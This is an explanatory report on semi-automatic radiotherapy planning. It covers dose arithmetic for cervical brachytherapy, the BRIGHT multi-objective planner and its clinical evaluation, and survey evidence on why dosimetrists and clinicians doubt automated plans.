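# Clinician trust in semi-automatic radiotherapy planning

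## How radiotherapy plans are made, automated and checked

Radiotherapy treats disease, nearly always cancer, with ionising radiation. The radiation damages the DNA of tumour cells until they can no longer divide, and it harms healthy cells in its path in the same way. More than half of all people with cancer receive radiotherapy at some point, according to Chow, in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026). Each patient needs a treatment plan that specifies in full how the radiation will reach them and the dose expected at each point in the body.

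Specialists have long built radiotherapy plans by hand, adjusting and recalculating until the result looked good enough. Software can now do much of that work in minutes. In semi-automatic planning, the software generates one or more complete plans, and a clinician selects, adjusts and approves the one to use. Experienced teams often doubt such plans at first, sometimes with good reason.

### One patient, from scan to treatment

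Locally advanced cervical cancer is a useful example because its treatment usually combines the two main forms of radiotherapy. In external beam radiotherapy, a machine outside the body aims beams at the pelvis from many directions. In brachytherapy, a small radioactive source moves into an applicator inside the uterus and vagina and stops at a series of positions next to the tumour. The patients in *Cervical Cancer Brachytherapy Dose Escalation Protocol* (2026) had 25 external sessions over several weeks, then three weekly brachytherapy sessions.

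Planning starts with a CT scan, which radiation therapy technologists (called therapeutic radiographers in Britain) take while the patient lies in the position they will hold during treatment. CT shows the density of each tissue, which the software uses to calculate dose. Patients often have an MRI scan too, because MRI distinguishes tumour from normal soft tissue more clearly.

The radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of her treatment, then draws or corrects the contours. These outline the target, which is the tumour and the surrounding tissue thought to hold cancer cells, and the organs at risk, which in her case are the bladder, the rectum and the sigmoid colon (the last bend of bowel above the rectum). Every later step depends on these contours. If the bladder contour is a centimetre out, the planning software will protect the wrong tissue and still report a good bladder dose. Chow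 writes that doctors disagree about where to draw the contours, enough to change the dose in ways that matter clinically.

Next the oncologist writes the prescription, which sets the target's dose, the number of sessions and the dose limits for the organs. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning, build most routine external beam plans in American departments. Medical physicists more often plan brachytherapy and other special procedures, as Dongxu Wang describes in *Medical physicist should be a planner in the treatment planning process* (2025).

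A physicist then checks that the calculation is sound and that the machine can deliver the plan. The oncologist judges whether the dose suits the patient, and approves the plan or sends it back. Technologists then position the patient and deliver the treatment. In brachytherapy, the same steps often fit into a single day while the patient waits with the applicator already in place, so longer planning prolongs the patient's discomfort.

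### Dose, and why the aims conflict

The unit of dose is the gray (Gy), one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Grays from different schedules do not simply add up, because a few large sessions do more damage than many small ones with the same total. Clinicians therefore convert each schedule to its equivalent in sessions of 2 Gy, known as EQD2:

EQD2 = D × (d + α/β) / (2 + α/β)

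Here D is the total dose, d is the dose per session, and α/β describes how a tissue responds to session size. By convention α/β is 10 Gy for tumour and 3 Gy for the organs, and a low value means large sessions are especially harmful. For 45 Gy in 25 external sessions of 1.8 Gy, the formula gives 44.3 Gy for the target and almost the same, 43.2 Gy, for the bladder or rectum. A single brachytherapy session of 7 Gy gives 9.9 Gy for tumour but 14 Gy for an organ that receives the full amount, so brachytherapy is worth doing only because the organs receive less than the tumour.

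Teams set dose-volume aims, which are numerical goals that tie a dose to a volume of tissue. The usual aim for the target is D90, the dose that at least 90% of the target receives. For an organ it is D2cc, the minimum dose in its most irradiated 2 cubic centimetres. Organ aims often have two tiers, a preferred value and a higher one that is still acceptable. *MRI-Directed Brachytherapy for Cancer of the Uterine Cervix* gives the two-tier recommendations of GEC-ESTRO, the European brachytherapy society. The table compares them with the doses that 60 patients at eight hospitals received in *Dosimetric feasibility of computed tomography-based image-guided brachytherapy in locally advanced cervical cancer*, a Japanese study whose own limits equalled the upper tier.

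| Organ at risk | Preferred D2cc (EQD2) | Acceptable maximum | Median in the Japanese study (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | below 80 Gy | below 90 Gy | 68.9 Gy (46.5–84.9) |
| Rectum | below 65 Gy | below 75 Gy | 57.1 Gy (39.8–72.1) |
| Sigmoid colon | below 70 Gy | below 75 Gy | 57.2 Gy (39.2–71.2) |

These limits leave little room for brachytherapy. If external treatment has already given the rectum 43.2 Gy, a maximum of 75 Gy leaves 31.8 Gy. Over three sessions, that allows about 5.9 Gy of actual dose per session to the most exposed 2 cubic centimetres. By the same calculation, the bladder's 90 Gy limit allows about 7.5 Gy per session.

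The target needs as high a dose as possible, but it sits between those organs, sometimes only millimetres away. Close to a brachytherapy source, dose falls off roughly with the square of the distance, so tissue twice as far away gets about a quarter as much. To reach the far edge of a large tumour, the source has to stay in place longer, which gives the nearest part of the bladder wall a higher dose. External beams also expose healthy tissue, because they pass through it on the way to and from the target.

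Every plan involves this conflict, although better equipment can ease it. In the Japanese study, the teams added needles to the applicator in 76 of 233 sessions so that the source could travel into the tumour, and for bulky targets the needles raised D90 significantly. Where the conflict remains, someone has to rank the aims. *High dose-rate tandem and ovoid brachytherapy in cervical cancer* puts tumour dose first in curative treatment and accepts that organ limits may sometimes be exceeded. Meeting every aim is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan to be the right one.

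### Planning by hand

Brachytherapy shows the underlying arithmetic most plainly. The dose at any point *i* in the body is a sum over the source positions *j*:

D_i = Σ_j A_ij t_j

Here t_j is how long the source rests at position *j*, and A_ij is the dose per second that it delivers from there to point *i*. Physics and geometry fix the A values, and the planner chooses the times. In modern external beam treatment, the unknowns are instead the strengths of small pieces of beam, which can number in the thousands.

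In inverse planning, a person states the doses wanted and an optimiser searches for the thousands of settings that come close to delivering them. The optimiser minimises a single score, F = Σ_k w_k f_k, where each f_k measures how badly the plan violates one aim and each weight w_k sets how much that violation counts. The weights are hard to choose because they have no direct clinical meaning. Doubling the bladder's weight does not halve the bladder's dose, and nobody can know the effect until the optimiser has run again. The dosimetrist therefore checks each result, changes a weight, may draw an artificial structure to reduce the dose in a particular area, and reruns the optimiser. This continues until the aims are met or time runs out, and in either case the dosimetrist does not know whether a better plan was possible.

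*Automated treatment planning systems should be designed to minimize human intervention* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) is a published debate in which Carlos Cardenas argues for the motion and Joseph Harms against it. Cardenas relies on a study by Nelms and colleagues, who gave planners at many institutions the same unambiguous task and still saw wide differences in plan quality. Neither the planning system, the delivery technique nor the planners' backgrounds explained the differences. Harms accepts that plan quality varies but disagrees that minimizing human intervention is the remedy.

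### Three kinds of automated planner

Some automated planners predict a dose from past patients' plans. Knowledge-based planning, the established version, uses a library of approved plans to model how the doses achieved in organs around a target relate to the organs' position. For a new patient, it estimates which organ doses should be achievable, and the optimiser uses these estimates as goals. Newer systems use deep learning to predict the whole three-dimensional dose from the scan and contours. A further step then has to find machine settings that reproduce the predicted dose.

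Models built from earlier plans make planning more consistent. In a prostate study by Scaggion and colleagues, which Cardenas cites, seven planners of varying experience planned 15 patients with and without a model built from 70 earlier plans. The middle half of their quality scores covered about half as wide a range with the model. However, a model built on one hospital's plans also absorbs that hospital's habits. Chow finds that dose prediction works best at fairly uniform sites such as the prostate and is less consistent in the head and neck, where anatomy is more variable and more organs have competing dose limits.

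Other planning systems follow rules or templates. A department writes down its usual beam arrangement, aims and priorities, and a script applies them. Some scripts also include if-then steps that imitate what a dosimetrist would do next, such as tightening an objective and running again if the rectum dose is too high. Staff can read the rules, so they can usually tell why a plan came out as it did. But the rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw, and *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* (2026) reports that early rule-based systems handled anatomical variety poorly.

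Optimisers that search afresh for each patient need neither a library nor a fixed ranking of the aims. Multi-criteria optimisation keeps the aims separate and looks for Pareto-optimal plans, which cannot improve on one stated objective without getting worse on another. For example, suppose plan A gives the target 70 Gy and the bladder 75 Gy, plan B gives them 68 and 70, and plan C gives them 67 and 72. Plan C is ruled out because plan B gives the target more dose and the bladder less. Choosing between A and B requires clinical judgement, so the software can present both. BRIGHT, a brachytherapy planner, uses this approach. In external beam work, *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) attributes the method's limited uptake to the work of generating the set of plans, moving through it, and converting the chosen plan into one a machine could deliver.

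Commercial products often combine these methods. For example, a template may set the aims, a model may tighten them for the patient's anatomy, and an optimiser then searches for a plan that meets them.

In semi-automatic planning, software does the repeated tuning, while people still define the target, set the prescription and dose limits, choose among plans or change one, and approve the result. Cardenas wants staff to intervene rarely, and only when an automatic check flags a plan. Harms replies that people who seldom handle the system will not learn how it fails. He cites a survey from 2020 and 2021 in which 62% of dosimetrists said that difficulty in modifying automated plans made the plans less useful. Cardenas takes the same figure as a reason to build planners whose first plan needs no changes. Both may be right about different patients, so it matters how often a clinic treats difficult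 cases.

### How widely clinics use it

Automatic contouring is now common. The Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical oncology workforce census report* found that 81% of British cancer centres used AI to outline tumours, organs or both. Every centre replied to the census, according to the college's news release *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. *Contouring in transition* (2025) found that about two thirds of its 163 respondents, who were oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, used such software routinely.

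Figures for automated planning are patchier and lower than those for contouring. The British census reports that 35% of centres use AI to check plans but gives no figure for generating them, and AI to "plan" treatment in the news release means contouring. *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88% of the American AI users surveyed used AI for contouring and 24% for planning. In the older *A Japanese national survey on IMRT/SBRT in 2023*, 18 of 296 facilities (about 6%) used knowledge-based or AI tools to optimise plans, and 47 (about 16%) used them for contouring. The survey question excluded scripts, so it missed some of the rule-based planning described above.

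Averages also don't show that automation is routine in some clinics. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (2026) reports that one centre has planned 1,000 consecutive head and neck patients with an automated script. Harms calls automated planning an integral part of the workflow in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff make a new plan from the day's scan while the patient lies on the treatment table and have no time to do it any other way.

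Part of the gap probably comes from how easily people can check the result. An oncologist can see on the scan whether a bladder contour follows the bladder. A plan is harder to check because it balances competing goals, and a better balance might have been possible. The same divide exists on a smaller scale within contouring. Of the seven hospitals in *Quality assurance incorporating artificial intelligence-generated reference contours* (2026), six used AI to outline organs and none used it for targets, whose edges depend on clinical judgement about where cancer cells may have spread.

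### Trust and reliance

Usage figures measure reliance, meaning whether people approve a system's plan, edit it, or discard it and start again. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the plan will be good. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a physicist may approve a plan they doubt because there is no time to make another, or rebuild one they trust because department policy requires it.

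Both sides of the debate cite a breast cancer study by Bakx and colleagues, in which 37 of 50 software-produced plans (74%) met every clinical goal without changes. Small manual adjustments raised the share to 86%, but dosimetrists also adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal. Cardenas regards this as tweaking that adds variation and work without necessarily helping the patient. Harms thinks the adjustments reflect aspects of plan quality that numbers don't capture. Deciding between these views would require evidence on whether the adjusted plans were better, which a count of adjustments doesn't provide.

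A clinic needs calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is for the case at hand. A team that trusts the system too little may discard a sound plan and use scarce hours making another, which may be worse. Delaying treatment is also risky. In a meta-analysis by Hanna and colleagues, cited by Cardenas, each four-week delay to curative radiotherapy for head and neck cancer was associated with a 9% higher risk of death. Planning is only one source of delay, so automating it can recover only some of that time.

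The harm from too much trust is harder to notice, because a bad plan that nobody questions goes to the patient. Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, drew on aviation's experience with automated systems and listed complacency and over-reliance among the main risks for radiotherapy. Harms describes how this could happen with a lung cancer patient who also has interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs and leaves them less able to tolerate radiation. An automated planner set up for ordinary lung patients may produce a plan that meets every planning aim but gives this patient's lungs more dose than they can safely take. Because the software's reputation comes from patients without this disease, a reviewer should check this plan much more closely than a routine one.

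## How a planner that offers many plans works

BRIGHT gives the clinical team a set of brachytherapy plans for each patient. Researchers at Amsterdam University Medical Centers (Amsterdam UMC), Leiden University Medical Center and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, developed it. Amsterdam doctors began treating prostate cancer with it in 2020, and a Leiden team has since tested a version for cervical cancer on ten past patients' cases. Elekta, which sells brachytherapy equipment, has supported much of the research. Most of the evidence below comes from the developers.

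### What goes in

BRIGHT sets only the dwell times, which are how long the source stays at each position. Staff supply the contours, the location of the applicator and needles on the scan, the positions the source may use, the prescribed dose and the aims. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri-objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy*, tested the cervical version on past scans from 123 patients. The implants had 88 source positions on average and as many as 223, so the planner had many dwell times to set.

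To score a plan, BRIGHT places 20,000 random points in each region and calculates the dose at each one. The bladder's D2cc is the lowest dose among the hottest points that together represent 2 cubic centimetres. Most other automated planners replace measures like this with smooth approximations because their optimisers need gradients. BRIGHT doesn't need them, so it can work directly on the numbers that clinicians read.

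The aims for cervical cancer come from EMBRACE-II, an international protocol that states them as totals for the whole treatment. The software plans one session at a time, so it needs each session's share of the dose, which can be calculated with the EQD2 formula. The Leiden patients had 45 Gy in 25 external sessions, equivalent to 44.3 Gy for tumour, as calculated above. The usual four brachytherapy sessions of 7 Gy add 4 × 7 × (7 + 10) / 12 = 39.7 Gy, for a total of about 84 Gy.

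EMBRACE-II sets a target D90 of at least 90 Gy, so brachytherapy has to supply 45.75 Gy. Solving 4d(d + 10) / 12 = 45.75 gives d = 7.7 Gy, which is rounded up to 7.8 Gy in the developers' table of aims. Raising the dose per session by about a tenth therefore adds 6 Gy to the total. The same calculation for the bladder, with an α/β of 3 Gy and a preferred maximum of 80 Gy, allows just under 5.5 Gy per session.

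This conversion assumes four equal sessions. BRIGHT plans each session separately and does not yet account for the dose delivered in earlier ones, although Dutch clinics give three or four sessions and judge the total dose.

### Two scores for every plan

BRIGHT sorts the protocol's aims into two groups. Coverage aims ask for enough dose in the target, and sparing aims mostly limit the dose to organs. Each group gets one score, which van der Meer, Bosman and colleagues (2020), in *Bi-objective optimization of catheter positions for high-dose-rate prostate brachytherapy*, write in its plainest form:

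Coverage index = smallest value of (achieved − aim) over all coverage aims

Sparing index = smallest value of (aim − achieved) over all sparing aims

Each index is the plan's margin on its worst-performing aim. If the coverage index is zero or more, the plan meets every coverage aim, and the sparing index works the same way. The developers call the region where both indices are at least zero the Golden Corner.

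When plans are compared on the two scores, one plan Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto front.

The table shows three plans for an invented patient. The doses are also invented, and are given as EQD2 totals to keep the sums simple. BRIGHT instead uses doses per session and rescales the differences to compare them.

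| Invented patient | Aim (Gy) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target D90 | at least 90 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Remaining visible tumour D98 | at least 95 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Bladder D2cc | at most 80 | 78 | 83 | 79 |
| Rectum D2cc | at most 65 | 62 | 64 | 60 |
| Sigmoid D2cc | at most 70 | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| **Coverage index** | | **+2** | **+4** | **+1** |
| **Sparing index** | | **+1** | **−3** | **0** |

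Plan A dominates plan C because it scores higher on both indices. Neither A nor B dominates the other. B covers the tumour better, but its bladder dose of 83 Gy is 3 Gy over the aim, which puts it outside the Golden Corner. A doctor who feared a recurrence might still choose B, since the protocol accepts up to 90 Gy.

Plan C gives the rectum 2 Gy less than plan A. That could matter a great deal to a patient whose rectum had received radiation before, but the sparing index doesn't reflect this difference because the sigmoid is the worst-placed organ in both plans. BRIGHT would discard C. A doctor who wanted a plan like C would have to tighten the rectum aim and run the search again.

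During the search, the software uses a slightly more detailed score. It adds up all the differences in a group, weighting each one ten times as heavily as the next worst. The plan can then keep improving on the other aims when the worst one is stuck, and the search continues after the plan has met every aim.

### How the search improves the plans

The search method is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and repeatedly makes new ones from the best. Dickhoff, Creutzberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Objective Configuration in Bi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, describe one round, or generation, of an earlier cervical version that had 96 plans in its population:

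1. The software selects the best 35% of the plans, judged by dominance, and divides them into five clusters.
2. In each cluster, it estimates how the dwell times vary from plan to plan. It treats source positions that lie close together as a group, because their doses overlap.
3. It draws new dwell times for one group at a time and tries them in a plan. If the plan improves, the change stays. Otherwise the old times go back in.
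4. It stores the best plans found so far, up to 1,000 of them, in an archive. When a new plan dominates an archived one, the archived plan drops out.

Changing only a few dwell times at a time saves a lot of computing, since the software recalculates the dose from only those positions. The newer version uses a population of 288 plans and runs on a graphics processor. Its slowest case took 2.8 minutes, or 3.7 with an extra rule about the shape of the dose. For most patients, a plan reaches the Golden Corner after about 10 seconds.

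The resulting plans are only approximately Pareto-optimal. The search is partly random, so two runs on the same patient give slightly different sets of plans, and there is no guarantee that a better plan doesn't exist. The developers ran the search 30 times per case and judged the differences too small to matter clinically. After the search, the software recalculates every plan with more points, so a plan that only just met its aims can then fall slightly short.

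### Why two objectives were not enough

For cervical cancer, optimising for the EMBRACE-II aims alone produced plans that surpassed every aim but that clinicians still found unacceptable. The aims measure how much of a contoured structure receives a given dose. They don't cover healthy tissue that nobody has outlined and barely constrain where the highest doses fall inside the target, so an optimiser can score very well with a strange dose distribution.

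Dickhoff, Scholman and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping your best options open with AI-based treatment planning*, show that different plans can meet the same aims. They had the software search for plans that met the aims equally well but differed as much as possible in dose. For one cervical cancer patient, two such plans agreed to within 0.1 Gy on all nine dose measures, although the source stopped in different needles.

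The 2022 version dealt with this by adding aims, such as a cap on how much unoutlined tissue may receive the full prescribed dose. It mixed these aims into the two existing indices, started each aim at its strictest value and loosened it in steps if no plan could reach it. Medical specialists preferred the results in eight of ten cases. But the indices no longer showed directly whether a plan met the protocol, and the search took longer.

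The current version keeps the extra aims out of the two protocol indices and puts them in a third objective, the least added index. A hospital can change this objective to suit its own practice without changing the meaning of the Golden Corner.

When a Leiden planning team reviewed the sets of plans for six patients, it rejected every plan for two of them. In those plans, the high-dose region had split into separate parts because that was the best way to protect a bladder and rectum lying close to the target. The developers then required the region receiving at least 250% of the prescribed dose to form one connected volume. With this change, the team found at least one acceptable plan for each of the six patients.

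Some of these extra aims rest on habit as much as on evidence. Clinicians traditionally want a pear-shaped dose around the applicator, but the developers point out that no clinical study has explicitly proved it superior. They suspect that an unbroken high-dose region matters more than the pear shape.

Adding the third objective doesn't seem to make plans much worse on the official aims. In the 2024 study, the researchers took the most balanced BRIGHT plan for each session of 36 past patients and added up each patient's doses. These plans met all the EMBRACE-II aims for 84% of patients, compared with 47% for the plans used in treatment. (The group's later paper gives 89% instead of 84%.) The comparison favours BRIGHT because it uses only measures that the software optimises directly. The doctors who made the original plans may have accepted a missed aim for a reason that the aims don't cover.

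### What the user can do

*End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes the screen that clinicians use for cervical cancer. The front appears as a curve of dots, one for each plan, running from high sparing to high coverage. The screen marks the Golden Corner, so a user can see whether any plan meets the whole protocol. If the corner is empty, the clinician has to relax at least one aim for this patient. Colour shows the third objective, which needs no axis because it rises and falls closely with sparing.

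The screen opens on the most balanced plan, the one whose lower index is highest. For the invented patient, that would be plan A. Clicking another dot or moving down a list of plans updates the table of doses and the dose drawn over the scan. Users can mark favourites and put two of them side by side, with a map between them showing where each plan gives more dose than the other.

If no plan on the front is quite right, the user can change the optimisation problem. Every source position has a maximum dwell time, 150 seconds by default, which the user can lower or set to zero to switch the position off. Users can also edit a dose aim or change the share of the total time that the source may spend in the needles. The software then re-optimises from the existing plans, which takes about 30 seconds, and keeps the old set for comparison. In one test in the 2024 study, tightening a patient's bladder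 aim from 5.5 to 4.8 Gy per session lowered the bladder dose from 5.5 to 5.2 Gy, and the new plan still met all the original aims.

The interface has no control for setting a single dwell time without changing anything else. To do that, staff export the plan to Oncentra, a commercial planning system made by Elekta.

Neighbouring plans on the front can also have quite different dose distributions, even though their scores are similar. *Ensuring smoothly navigable approximation sets by Bezier curve parameterizations* (Maree, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2020) proposes a search that forces the plans to lie along a smooth curve. The cervical version instead drops plans that gain a little on one objective but lose a lot on another, so the user has fewer plans to go through.

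### The first patients in Amsterdam

The first treatment with a BRIGHT plan took place on 17 March 2020, according to ERCIM News' *Artificial intelligence by CWI and Amsterdam UMC* (2020). Barten, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice*, followed the first 14 patients, all men with prostate cancer who had a single 15 Gy brachytherapy session after 12 external-beam sessions. This version of BRIGHT had two objectives, built from three coverage aims and eight sparing aims.

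A radiation oncologist, a physicist and a technologist went through the front together and picked five plans. After the first evaluation they reduced the number to three, because comparing five took longer and added nothing. The early interface showed no dose distributions, so staff had to import the chosen plans into Oncentra to see them.

For all 14 patients, the set included plans in the Golden Corner. The team nevertheless spent time adjusting the chosen plan by hand in 13 of them. Nine of these adjustments were small, for example shortening a long stop that created a hot spot. The other four were larger, and each left the final plan short of at least one aim:

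- Staff found that they had marked one patient's catheter in the wrong place. They corrected it and adjusted the nearby dwell times by hand, because they had no time to run BRIGHT again. The plan then missed three prostate aims by small margins.
- Another patient had already had radiation to the rectum. The team wanted more sparing than the protocol asks for and lowered the prescription from 15 to 13 Gy.
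- In two patients, the catheters were badly placed for treating the base of the seminal vesicles, the glands behind the prostate. The cancer had not spread there, so the team accepted a lower dose. In one of them, 46% of that area received the intended dose, against an aim of 95%.

The last three plans were deliberate departures from the protocol, for reasons the software could not take into account. The first shows that the optimiser can carry an input error into the plan without correcting it. The plan looked fine on the front because the front was calculated for a catheter that wasn't there.

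An earlier blinded study of 18 past patients had suggested that the algorithm would be easier to introduce. Observers preferred plans from the same algorithm to the original clinical plans in 98% of comparisons. But they could only choose between finished plans, so the study couldn't show how often they would have wanted to change one.

Planning took a median of 42 minutes, about 16 for running BRIGHT and picking plans and 26 for importing plans and fine-tuning them by hand. Five recorded sessions under the hospital's earlier practice took a median of 33 minutes, but that figure left out approval and checks, so Barten and colleagues see a slight improvement. The study can't establish that BRIGHT saved time, because it had no comparison group and the two times were measured so differently. Barten and colleagues also write that seeing several solutions gave users confidence in their final choice,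 which is plausible, but they report no measurement of it.

The positions of the implanted catheters limit what any choice of dwell times can achieve, so Van der Meer and colleagues had the algorithm choose those positions too, using data from 26 past prostate patients. With eight catheters, it found plans that met every aim for 11 patients, compared with two when a simpler method placed the catheters by geometry alone. With 16 catheters, the figures were 20 and 19 of the 26.

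### What other planners show of the trade-off

Multi-criteria optimisation is already available in commercial systems for external beam treatment. In their paper on the interface, Dickhoff and colleagues argue that these systems combine the aims into a single weighted score and display one plan at a time, without showing how it relates to the alternatives. The vendors they looked at did not offer the feature for brachytherapy. Dickhoff and colleagues developed a rival product, however, and other descriptions of the method have users moving through a set of plans. A clinician using such a system may well be able to shift the balance between aims and watch the doses change. BRIGHT adds a picture of the whole range of plans, including whether any plan meets every aim.

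gMCO, a research planner for brachytherapy, also produces many plans. It tries many combinations of organ weights, and a physicist then looks for one that gives a good plan. The 2024 BRIGHT paper argues that this leaves a very large number of plans to inspect and that the right weights differ between patients.

Planners that produce a single plan don't directly show the trade-off. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Naderian, Soleimanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that learned by trial and error to adjust planning settings for external beam prostate treatment. In 74 patients, it raised the average plan quality score from 4.84 to 8.45. The reviewers note that its reasoning may be hard to interpret. A clinician can check the finished plan against the aims, but can't tell from it whether giving the bladder 2 Gy less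 would have reduced the tumour dose by a little or a lot. Finding out requires editing the plan or running another one.

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a model that plans permanent seed implants for prostate cancer in about 3 minutes, compared with 20 minutes by hand. Its developers counted 90% of the plans as acceptable, but 60% needed minor changes and 30% needed major ones.

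Some oncologists nonetheless prefer a single plan because it is simpler and quicker, as the BRIGHT developers acknowledge. *Prospective Evaluation of AI-Based BiCycle Autoplanning for Advanced Cervical Cancer Brachytherapy* (Rossi, Bijman and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical test of BiCycle, a planner from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam developed partly to shorten the patient's wait. BiCycle is an optimiser and doesn't learn from past plans, but it too produces one plan per patient. A team using it has less to review but must take more on trust about the plans it never sees.

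## Why experts doubt an automated plan at first

A team that has just installed an automated planner knows what its dosimetrists can do but hasn't yet seen how the software performs on its own patients. Some doubt is reasonable, and the team would also check a new dosimetrist's first plans closely. But people can reject the same plan for different reasons. One physicist may have found too much dose in healthy tissue, while another may find the plan odd or miss the work of making it.

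### Unfamiliar plans and unwritten aims

Specialists who plan cervical brachytherapy by hand start with standard dwell times in the applicator and then fine-tune them, as Dickhoff and colleagues describe. Their finished plans probably keep some of that starting pattern, and reviewers get used to seeing it. An optimiser that starts from a different pattern can meet the same aims with the source stopping in quite different places.

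Some researchers respond to this doubt by making automated plans look more like manual ones. *Dwell time shaping in inverse treatment planning for cervical brachytherapy* describes how adding artificial structures to the optimisation produced plans that resembled the manual ones, which the paper treats as the gold standard. The resemblance may well reassure a clinic, but it doesn't show that the plans are better, since the pear-shaped dose distribution they imitate is itself unproven. Doctors still have some reason to prefer the pear shape, because they have seen how patients fare after it and may have no comparable record for a new shape.

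Other objections concern things that matter to the patient but are missing from the software's aims. Medical experts told Dickhoff and colleagues that they used aims beyond the EMBRACE-II protocol, gave them different priorities and adjusted them for each patient. When the researchers wrote these aims down, each one needed a range instead of a single value. In one region next to the target, the limit on healthy tissue receiving the full prescribed dose ranged from 0.2% to 7%, because organs, tumour and implant lie differently in each patient. If an awkward implant made even the loosest value unachievable, the software could drop the aim.

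A planner can apply a rule and still struggle to state it in advance. The objection may then come out as "that doesn't look right", which a developer could easily mistake for stubbornness. In Leiden, the team was sceptical of every plan for two of six patients because the high-dose region was split, which the developers could fix. This kind of doubt is evidence about the aims that people gave the software.

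### What dosimetrists in California objected to

Dosimetrists do much of the work that automated planning would take over. In *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation* (2022), Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues surveyed dosimetrists in California about commercial software for contouring and planning between August 2020 and April 2021. They tested a draft on four dosimetrists in their own department and interviewed them about their answers. They contacted 171 others, mostly through LinkedIn, and 34 people from 23 institutions completed the survey.

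| Answer | Dosimetrists (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Would use automatic contouring more if it were more accurate | 30 (88%) |
| Would want to use automated planning if it worked well | 25 (74%) |
| Like automated planning because they can handle more patients | 23 (68%) |
| Would use automated planning more if the plans were easier to modify | 21 (62%) |
| Worry that automated planning will hurt the job market | 21 (62%) |
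| Enjoy optimising plans and don't want to give it up | 20 (59%) |
| Say automated planning takes longer than starting from scratch | 15 (44%) |
| Don't believe automated plans are as good | 14 (41%) |
| Have more confidence in automated plans | 10 (29%) |

Cardenas and Harms argue over the 62% who wanted plans that were easier to modify. Petragallo and colleagues conclude that these dosimetrists found automated plans hard to modify, which is a natural reading. But the question asked what would make people use the software more, and respondents could tick several answers, so some may have ticked this one without ever having struggled with a plan.

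A dosimetrist who built a plan knows which weight or artificial structure produced each of its features. Someone who receives a finished plan has to work that out before changing anything, and may find it quicker to start again. This would help explain why 44% said that automated planning took longer.

These answers describe the software of 2020 and 2021. The complaints about contouring accuracy were already out of date then, because only six of the 34 had used deep-learning contouring, which earlier studies had found significantly more accurate. Most of the others who had tried automatic contouring had used older products that fitted outlines from past patients onto the new scan.

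Many also feared that automation would let errors reach patients, but how many depended on the tool. Among people who had used each product, about half worried that automatic contouring could lead to treatment errors, compared with 38.5% for knowledge-based planning and 21.4% for software that automates a simpler technique, in which small beams inside a larger one even out the dose. A general dislike of machines would have produced similar figures for all of them. The groups were very small, though, with only six deep-learning users.

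Low use can reflect a lack of software or support rather than doubt. About a quarter of the respondents, mostly from outside academic centres, formed a group whose members all said they would be more likely to use automated planning if their clinic bought it and if their supervisor or physicist gave them more support. Among the rest, 37% said this about buying the software and 25% about support. The sample leaned towards younger people active on LinkedIn, with 62% under 40, so it can't show how common these views were among dosimetrists as a whole.

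### Planning as skilled work

Twenty of the 34 dosimetrists disliked automated planning because they enjoyed optimisation and didn't want to lose it. About 64% valued their planning skills highly and said they would be disappointed to see others value those skills less. A slight majority also expected routine automation to weaken their skills.

Optimisation is the part of planning where one dosimetrist can do visibly better than another. *The Radiation Therapist profession through the lens of new technology* presents automated planning as a way to stop plan quality depending on the planner's skill and training, and expects radiation therapists to take a larger part in evaluation and decisions. A hospital whose plans vary in quality has good reason to want this, but a skilled planner may take it to mean that her best work no longer makes a difference and that she will spend her days checking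 the software's plans.

The fear for jobs also has some basis. *Automation and artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* reports that some departments have already moved planning staff to treatment or research, and predicts that many departments will need fewer people for planning. Half of the Californian respondents thought automation would replace most manual optimisation before the end of their careers.

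Fear of losing work to automation doesn't make a plan better or worse, but it could affect how someone judges the plan. A person who would rather keep the work has a motive to find fault with the software. They may also look harder and find real faults, so having a motive doesn't make their doubts wrong. Petragallo and colleagues didn't test whether people with more fear for their jobs rated plans differently.

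Despite their attachment to the work, 25 of the 34 said they would want to use automated planning if it worked well. Professional worry also depends on whose work the software takes over. In *Contouring in transition*, where nine in ten respondents were doctors, 93.2% did not think that automatic contouring threatened the radiation oncologist's reason for existing. Dosimetrists surveyed about software that optimises plans are being asked about a task much closer to the centre of their job.

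### Software that gives no reasons

A deep-learning planner can predict a dose without any explanation that a clinician could follow. In the American survey by Sohn and colleagues, 42 of the 80 respondents wrote comments about barriers to using AI more deeply. Transparency was the most common topic, raised by 16 people, or 38% of those who commented and 20% of the whole sample. Validation and quality checks came next, with 13 comments.

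Clinicians can want reasons for a plan without distrusting the software. Heising (2023), in *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, surveyed 206 people working in radiotherapy and radiology. In a preliminary analysis, most seemed to have high trust in AI but still wanted to be able to interpret its results. Heising argues that explanations may help by giving clinicians a feeling of control, but the analysis had not yet tested this idea.

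Software that does not explain its choices is less of a problem for a treatment plan than for a diagnosis, because a physicist can calculate the dose from the machine settings without knowing how the software chose them. The lack of explanation therefore gives a reviewer little reason to doubt the displayed dose, but some reason to doubt that it is the best available.

### Does experience build trust?

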